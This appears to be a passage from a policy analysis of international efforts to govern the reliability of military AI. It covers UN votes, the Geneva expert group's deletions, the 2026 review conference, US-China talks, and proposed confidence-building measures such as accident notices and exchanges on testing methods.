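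So a government that sees a prisoner's dilemma here must think that its own failures would harm it less than the lead would benefit it. That is hard to reconcile with a deep fear of unreliable AI. The exception is a failure that mostly harms others, such as a strike on another country's civilians. A government could take that risk seriously and still want its rival to promise first.

### Votes in the General Assembly

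In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a resolution on military AI in general and 164 to 6 for one on autonomous weapons, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook. The United States and Russia opposed both. China abstained on autonomous weapons, but neither opposed the military AI resolution nor abstained on it.

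Neither resolution required any testing. The one on military AI scheduled three days of informal talks for June 2026, and the other encouraged the expert group in Geneva to finish its work. The United States had voted for similar resolutions in 2024, but it now objected that the military AI text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration and greater geopolitical tension probably contributed to the reversal on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's AI testing manual was in force when the American delegation voted no, so the vote is poor evidence that American officials had stopped worrying about reliability.

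Governments were more specific when they only had to give opinions. For a report that the UN secretary-general published in June 2025, 31 member states submitted views on military AI outside autonomous weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues' summary, states wanted measures to prevent malfunctions, clear limits on where and how a system operates, less bias, and systems that people can understand and trace. Some submissions listed a lower probability of error than humans among AI's advantages. A year earlier, 73 states had submitted views on autonomous weapons. The smaller response on other military AI probably means that many governments have no settled position yet on the planning and intelligence tools that militaries are adopting fastest.

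| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| American-led declaration, 2023 | Led it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
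| REAIM declaration, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | No endorsement reported |
| Expert group's report on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Review conference mandate, November 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |

The last two texts are the only ones that all three governments accepted, and both came from a forum where any of the three could have blocked the result.

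### What the Geneva experts wrote and then removed

Since 2017, a group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, the group worked on elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit the use of a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. Under the draft, states should carry out "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations", and take measures against biased data and automation bias. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through "real-time machine learning". Burenok raised almost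 the same concern in *Military Thought*. The main prohibitions are firm, but most of the technical provisions use "should", and the ones on bias add "as much as possible". Like the Pentagon's directive, the draft sets no failure rate.

That draft contained neither "reliable" nor "predictable". Both words were in the text by the following September but were later removed, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Citing documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, the Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had several provisions deleted on the last day. One required systems to operate predictably and reliably, another concerned ethics, and a third required people to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled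 to keep up with the changes.

Xinhua had an obvious reason to publicise the story, but *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, gives the same account of the rule on reviewing targets. Both reports rely on the Post. An automatic transcript of a UN meeting the following week, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, provides better support. Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, but named no country. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) had reported on the final day of the talks that US and Russian opposition put the whole result in doubt.

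France's delegate listed several subjects missing from the final report, and most of them concern reliability.

| Engineers' concern | In the draft or later text | What happened in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How to test | Testing with realistic simulations | France: technical characteristics of tests missing |
| Weapons that change themselves | No significant change to the mission without a human | France: limits missing |
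| Updates and retraining | Legal review of changes that affect targeting | France: missing; United States: needs more time |
| Consistent behaviour | Systems to work predictably and reliably | Deleted, according to the Post |
| Errors in choosing targets | Human review before a strike | Deleted, according to the Post |
| Automation bias | Measures to reduce it | No deletion reported |

The group seems to have dropped the limit on self-changing weapons very late. A few hours before it adopted its report, according to a United Nations transcript of its last day, Türkiye's delegate was still stating for the record how her government interpreted a paragraph on mission parameters. Some of the substance survived. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told the later meeting that the risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its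 anticipated effects in different circumstances. A tester could use that requirement to justify extensive testing, because nobody can anticipate a drone's effects in fog without having tried it in fog, but a government that wanted to test very little could also accept it.

The report also settled which weapons it covers, a question that had divided the experts for years. According to the chair, coverage depends on a system's capabilities, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone told to attack any armoured vehicle it finds would be covered because it chooses its target from a category, but its use against a particular column of tanks that officers had picked out would not.

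### Why governments refused

The American position is the strangest, because the Pentagon's own directive already requires much of what American diplomats resisted, including new reviews of modified weapons. In Geneva the American delegate said the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how to review modified systems. The United States has also argued that human judgment and control are useful guidance for obeying the law, not existing legal requirements. Both points are consistent with a government that takes testing seriously but wants to set its own rules. The Pentagon was also rewriting its directive at the time, and may not have wanted to make international commitments on requirements it was about to reconsider.

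Russia's delegate gave a broader reason, saying that existing humanitarian law fully covers weapons with AI, that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Like Russia's UN mission in 2022, he was more confident in such weapons than Glukhov or Burenok, and said they could significantly reduce harm.

China said very little. Its delegate welcomed the report, supported developing the rules further and hoped for a mandate acceptable to all. China had explicitly mentioned reliability in its 2021 paper, but the reports of the deletions do not say whether it tried to keep the word in 2026.

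Other governments had more practical worries. Türkiye stated that nothing in the text should require it to share source code or training data. Outside inspectors would want both, so a promise to test military AI would be hard to verify without them. India did not want rules to stigmatise new technology. France, Austria and Switzerland wanted to go further than the report did.

### The review conference of November 2026

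The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed that members negotiate rules. Russia and other countries held up the talks, which ran past their Friday deadline, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Early on Saturday the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

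Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal for a binding protocol was weakened. It had majority support early in the week, but by Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

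Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account comes from informal conversations, but the outcome he describes matches the ABC News report. He says the argument was almost entirely about legal form. That night, nobody seems to have discussed how to test a weapon, so the result is better evidence of governments' dislike of being legally bound than of their confidence in AI.

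### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed the technology's risks and global governance, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two sides issued separate accounts of the talks and made no joint commitments.

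Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further in November 2024 when, according to the American account, they affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, describes the principle more broadly, as keeping the weapons themselves always under human control. The difference matters for reliability. If an early-warning program mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack and a president who trusted it ordered a strike, the American wording would still be satisfied, because a human made the decision.

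*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) reports Chinese analysts' concern that AI could shorten the time for decisions and produce inaccurate assessments from thin or biased data. They also worry that neither side could understand the basis for the other's AI decisions in a crisis. The two leaders' statement addresses none of these concerns. Like *PLA Daily*'s position on human command, it establishes who makes decisions but does not address whether the information they rely on is accurate.

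Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, and both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI. In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch an official dialogue. Xiao and colleagues mention no commitments on testing or military systems from either meeting.

Unofficial talks have lasted longer. Since October 2019, Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, have held 14 rounds on AI and international security and produced three reports on terminology. Agreed definitions are useful because authors mean such different things by "control". Xiao Qian, a deputy director at the Tsinghua centre, writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns, and that a government may mistake another's malfunction for an attack. Participants choose to attend these talks, so they are probably more worried and more cooperative than their governments.

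Even Sun, who favours cooperation, advises against rushing into substantive military talks. He lists hallucination and the difficulty of interpreting large models among the subjects for the two countries to discuss, but under non-military affairs.

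## Which shared concerns could support norms or exchanges

Governments that refuse binding promises about military AI may still accept smaller steps, such as warning each other about accidents. These confidence-building measures are voluntary and meant to prevent a war neither side intends. Imbrie and Kania evaluated several of them in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019). Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out a longer list in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security. Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons. In his study of Chinese journals, Bresnick suggested American-Chinese talks on testing standards, nuclear command and confidence-building measures, though he doubted that military talks could produce binding agreements.

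Four questions help to sort the proposals. The first is whether both sides already name the problem, because if only one does, the other will probably suspect a trap. The second is whether they can discuss it without exposing weaknesses, since officers won't speak frankly if an honest answer shows a rival what to attack. The third is whether each side can see if the other complies. The fourth is whether both gain, so that neither has a reason to withdraw. The table gives rough judgments for the United States and China, which most of the recent proposals address.

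| Proposal | Both name the problem | Safe to discuss | Compliance visible | Both gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared glossary | Yes | Yes | Partly | A little |
| Testing methods without data | Yes | Mostly | Poorly | Yes, unevenly |
| Notice of accidents | Yes | Mostly | Only for visible accidents | Yes, in a crisis |
| Rules for uncrewed craft | Partly | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Limits in nuclear command | Yes | In general terms | Hardly at all | Yes |

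### A shared glossary

A glossary is the easiest proposal to carry out, and Tsinghua and Brookings have already started one in their talks. It would be most useful for events that the two sides might classify differently. CNAS points out that an autonomous system can do something its commander would never have wanted even when it hasn't malfunctioned. Suppose an uncrewed boat fires, as programmed, on a fishing vessel that has crossed a line on the boat's map. Under the Pentagon's directive, this would probably count as an unintended engagement, but an engineer might report that the boat worked as designed.

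Definitions alone may not reveal such a disagreement. A better method would be to give both sides the same 20 invented accidents and ask them to classify each as a malfunction, operator error, enemy interference or intended behaviour. If they agreed on 17, the other three would show which definitions needed more work.

Agreeing on shared terms for AI failures would not expose any real weapon. Each side could check whether the terms later appeared in the other's published manuals, but not in its secret ones. The gain is small, because a shared word for a failure doesn't prevent it. But a warning about an accident is of little use if the two sides mean different things by "malfunction", so the more ambitious proposals depend partly on this one.

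### Testing methods without test data

CNAS proposes that governments publish how they test military AI while keeping the technical details of each system secret. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of weapons. It encourages other countries to conduct them but doesn't share its own reviews of particular weapons. *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, Imbrie and Kania's follow-up CSET article, suggests that discussions of testing could eventually extend to talks between militaries. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, more cautiously thinks "limited and localized" sharing of testing practices might be possible in future.

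The American and Chinese sides have both said that they cannot test an autonomous weapon in every situation, so they would have plenty to discuss, but an exchange of information would be unequal. The Pentagon has already published its manual and guidebooks, which Chinese readers can study without offering anything in return. China has published much less about how it tests its weapons. American officials would therefore learn more, while Chinese officials would mostly gain the chance to ask what the Pentagon's documents mean in practice.

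China has useful experience in a related area, AI incident reporting. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it, while American officials had discussed it but didn't know how best to design it. RAND considers such topics safer than technical ones. Unequal knowledge need not prevent cooperation. Hecker writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that when the two countries began working together, the United States led in every part of the nuclear field and China was a latecomer "eager to learn". That arrangement would be harder to repeat in AI, where the two countries compete closely.

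The Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared it with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. RAND credits earlier contact between experts for much of the success, and says a lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

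Another reason the locks were easy to share is that a lock controls who can fire a missile but doesn't make the missile more accurate. Most AI testing lacks this advantage, because a team that learns to find the faults in a tank recogniser will soon have a better one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) treats such capability gains as one of the main risks to weigh. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a list for unofficial American-Chinese talks, tries to limit them by favouring methods that add little to capability, such as anomaly detection, which identifies when a system is behaving dangerously. Even this could make a weapon more effective, since a drone that can detect its own likely errors wastes fewer munitions.

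The closest AI equivalent of the lock is the mechanism that makes a weapon break off its attack. Engineers could discuss how to test that a drone breaks off when it can no longer determine its position, or that an operator's abort command still works under jamming. They would have to leave out the frequencies and signals, because a rival who could imitate the abort command could disable the weapon. Without those details, sharing these tests would help a rival's targeting much less than sharing tests of target recognition would.

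### Notice of accidents

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if these could create the same risk, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would cross their own borders in the other's direction.

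Dong Ting, another contributor to Xiao and colleagues, recalls that one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link for urgent messages, and first formally used it during the 1967 Six-Day War. Dong argues that the link resolved no basic dispute but more than once gave leaders a few hours to think.

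Nobody knows how many wars these agreements prevented, but it is fairly clear why both governments accepted them. The events they covered were rare and easy to define, and the other side would probably have detected many of them anyway. A government that stayed silent about a stray missile would have looked guilty and gained very little.

Some AI accidents are visible to both sides, such as a collision between an uncrewed boat and a destroyer, but other AI failures leave no outward sign. When the American chatbot wrongly described the cargo of the Chinese ship, officials reportedly stopped the boarding in time, so China had nothing to see. A rule about physical accidents would not have covered this error, and militaries would almost certainly refuse a rule that required them to disclose every near miss, including mistakes nobody else had noticed.

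Qi wants a channel used only to establish whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, caused by spoofing, or spreading. It would not settle blame. His suggested minimal template covers the time of the incident, the sector affected, the sender's confidence about who caused it, any signs of spoofing, and the steps taken to contain it. After a collision, a navy might write that its boat had no order to approach, that the boat's satellite position had jumped shortly beforehand, and that the navy had recalled other boats of the same type. The message would contain nothing about how the boat recognises ships.

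The sender may not know the cause for days, so an early message can often say only "we did not order this". It could also be a lie. As an article in Lawfare points out, lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of what its user planned. Suppose a government thinks a collision is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It expects the other side to send a notice after 90% of accidents, and to send a false one after 30% of attacks. Once a notice arrives, the probability of an accident is

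(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

If attackers sent false notices 90% of the time, the probability would remain at 50% and the notice would be useless. A notice therefore needs to include a commitment that would disadvantage a liar. For example, the sender could agree to keep all boats of that type in port for two days. A navy with a real fault would want to do this anyway, but a navy in the middle of a planned attack would not. Satellites could check compliance.

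### Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with American and Soviet warships and aircraft that harassed one another. It required ships to keep well clear to avoid collisions, banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and set up annual meetings to review how the rules were working. Crews could see from the bridge whether the other side was complying. Both navies also wanted to avoid collisions, and their own officers handled complaints, so a dispute over one manoeuvre did not have to become one between governments.

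CNAS proposes a similar agreement for autonomous craft. Its main argument is that outsiders can observe what a drone does even though they can't inspect its code. Suppose the rule is to stay 500 metres from crewed ships, and a type of boat breaks it in one encounter out of 50. Observers who watched 100 independent encounters would have a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

of seeing at least one violation. None of the other proposals is as easy to check. But a software update can change the boat's behaviour overnight, so observations from before the update say less about what it will do next.

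Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the PLA called in February 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as an example. The two countries already have agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, signed in 1998 and 2014, but incidents have continued. They disagree about who may operate in some of these waters, and a captain who approaches closely may be carrying out his government's policy, which a rule against accidents can't prevent.

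Uncrewed craft also create a problem that the 1972 agreement did not have. If a rival knows that a boat will always turn away at 500 metres, it can herd the boat out of disputed water by sailing towards it. The boat's owner would then be tempted to reprogram it. CNAS gives an older example of rules that failed because obeying them put one side at a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law on captured merchant ships was designed for surface warships. Submarines could not follow it without surfacing and becoming easy targets, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

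Countries could instead announce their own rules. For example, each could declare that its autonomous craft will fire only if someone fires on them first. In principle, no craft would then start a fight, but this depends on sensors that can recognise an attack. In a hypothetical fleet of 50 boats on constant patrol, each boat might mistake a flare or an engine backfire for gunfire once in 10,000 hours. Together the boats would spend 1,200 hours a day at sea, so one of them would fire without having been attacked about every eight days. A human check before firing would solve this, but it would make the boats slower to defend themselves.

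### Limits on AI in nuclear command

The principle of human control that Washington and Beijing affirmed in 2024 does not cover the information behind a nuclear decision. This is a serious omission because, as Qi writes, AI is embedded at many points in systems that combine people and machines, not only in "controlling the button."

One way to extend the principle would be to borrow from a joint statement by Britain, France and the United States. According to Yuan, it calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" covers early warning and intelligence, where hallucination and distribution shift are most likely to matter. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and looking for risks at each step. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command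 unrealistic and wants the two countries to identify red lines that both could accept. A useful red line might be that no alert from a learned model reaches a leader until people have compared it with data from a different kind of sensor.

Outsiders could hardly check such a rule, since warning centres are among a government's most secret facilities. CNAS argues that cheating on a promise of human control would do little harm, because states would probably sign only if they already intended to keep control. Signing would therefore change little at first, though a public promise might make it harder for a later government to drift towards automation.

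CNAS's other nuclear proposal would ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, submarines and other vehicles meant to return. This ban is somewhat easier to verify, because a bomber without a cockpit is hard to hide forever. In 2021, CNAS knew of no country that had deployed such a craft. Russia is the obvious difficulty, because its officials had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber and it was developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

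A government's willingness to accept limits also depends on whether it thinks its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that states more confident that they could retaliate have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. Yuan finds that Chinese analysts worry about the United States using AI to locate China's missile launchers and submarines. If that worry grows, China may want faster, more automated warning systems even though its own experts distrust such systems. A promise about AI in command might therefore need to come with some restraint in using AI to find launchers, but neither military is likely to offer that restraint soon.

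Yuan recommends that the five long-established nuclear powers discuss the limits together and extend existing commitments to all five. Experts from these countries have already suggested a general declaration on keeping humans involved. But he notes that the United States and China have had no shared scare comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, which made Washington and Moscow take such talks seriously.

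### An exchange on testing, worked through

Suppose American and Chinese engineers agree to compare how they test image recognition. They choose a free, publicly available model that neither military uses, which sorts merchant ships into tankers, container ships and fishing boats. A university in a third country collects 3,000 new pictures, some taken at night or in fog, and shows them to neither side.

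Each side writes a plan for deciding whether the model is ready for a civilian coastguard to use. The plan states which conditions to test, how many pictures to use, how to keep test pictures separate from training pictures, and what result would keep the model out of service. Each side tries its plan on pictures it gathered from public sources and predicts how often the model will be wrong on the hidden set. Both give their plans and predictions to the university in sealed envelopes, so that neither can copy the other.

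The university then runs the model and opens the envelopes. Suppose the model is wrong on 12% of the hidden pictures, and one side predicted 11% while the other predicted 4%. With 3,000 pictures, chance would rarely move the result by more than about one percentage point, so the second side's plan has a real fault. The engineers read the plan and find that the test pictures came from the same summer voyages as the training pictures. The second side learns to collect its test data separately, and the first learns that its rival may be overestimating its own systems, which is useful to know in a crisis.

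| | Hands over | Withholds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | How testers build a hidden dataset; what triggers new tests after retraining | Results for any weapon; weaknesses found by its red teams |
| China | Its test standards, including drafts; lessons from civilian incident reporting | Results for any weapon; data from its exercises |
| Both | The sealed plan and prediction | Their own models, sensor data and pass marks for weapons |

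The plans could still reveal sensitive information. A team that asked for pictures of one particular strait in March fog, for example, would suggest a military interest in that place and season. The two sides should therefore agree on the list of weather, light and sea conditions before anyone writes a plan.

### Objections and replies

Critics of such exchanges argue that better testing makes weapons more usable. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. American officials refused to share nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that firmer control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Suppose a military uses a targeting aid 1,000 times a year and 2% of those uses go badly wrong, causing 20 failures. If better testing halves the failure rate but the military then uses the aid 3,000 times a year,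 it will have 30 failures. In this example, the exchange reduces failures only if use less than doubles.

The reply depends on how much doubts about reliability now hold militaries back, a question that Imbrie and Kania raised in 2019 but left for others to study. Purchase records since then suggest that these doubts hold militaries back little, at least when they buy software. The PLA's purchase notices and the Pentagon's AI strategy both set very short deadlines. If poor testing isn't slowing these purchases, better testing is unlikely to triple them. The reply is weaker for major weapons, which the public notices leave out.

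A more reliable weapon is also more dangerous to an adversary when it works as intended. CNAS leaves open whether an effective enemy system or an accident-prone one is the greater threat. The answer probably varies with the system. An American commander might prefer Chinese anti-ship missiles to be unreliable, but has good reason to want China's missile-warning software to work. This favours starting with warning systems and stop functions, and postponing target recognition until much later or excluding it.

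RAND considers the argument that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway, and replies that a lead of even a few months could matter. That is a fair point about new research, but it is much weaker for methods the Pentagon has already published in a manual.

Sharing test results could reveal vulnerabilities, so the exchange described above leaves them out. Sharing test methods is safer, but a gap in a method can still point to a weakness in the weapons that passed. For example, an engineer who noticed that a rival never tested in fog could infer that fog would be a good time to attack. Discussing only general procedures, as CNAS suggests, reduces this risk but makes the discussion less useful. Using a neutral model avoids this problem because participants can discuss in detail a system that neither side needs to protect.

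Another objection, largely correct, is that engineers don't set policy. The Pentagon's testers could not prevent the cuts to their office, and experts at unofficial talks can't commit their governments to anything. But contacts between experts can outlast official ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that American and Chinese experts met near Beijing in July 2026 to discuss nuclear security, at a centre their governments had opened together ten years earlier. Rivalry had since derailed the official cooperation.

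That example also supports the critics, because experts have met several times since 2018 without reviving the official work. The main benefit may come later. CNAS notes that some participants move into government, and the nuclear locks show that existing contacts can help once leaders decide to cooperate. For the meetings to have an effect sooner, each delegation would need someone who writes weapons requirements or approves test plans, as well as the researchers who usually attend.

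Each side should assume that the other will also use talks to gather intelligence. Some of this is intended, since a government that learns its rival tests carefully has less reason to expect an accident. Deception is the greater danger, because a delegation could describe an impressive test programme that its military doesn't follow, and its rival might become less cautious. CSET observes that militaries tend to assume the worst about one another, which offers some protection against deception but also makes honest statements less convincing.

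Sealed predictions would show whether a delegation's engineers know how to test, but not whether their military lets them. The behaviour of uncrewed craft at sea is better evidence of that. If a navy describes careful testing but its boats keep breaking the 500-metre rule, the other side has good reason to doubt the description.
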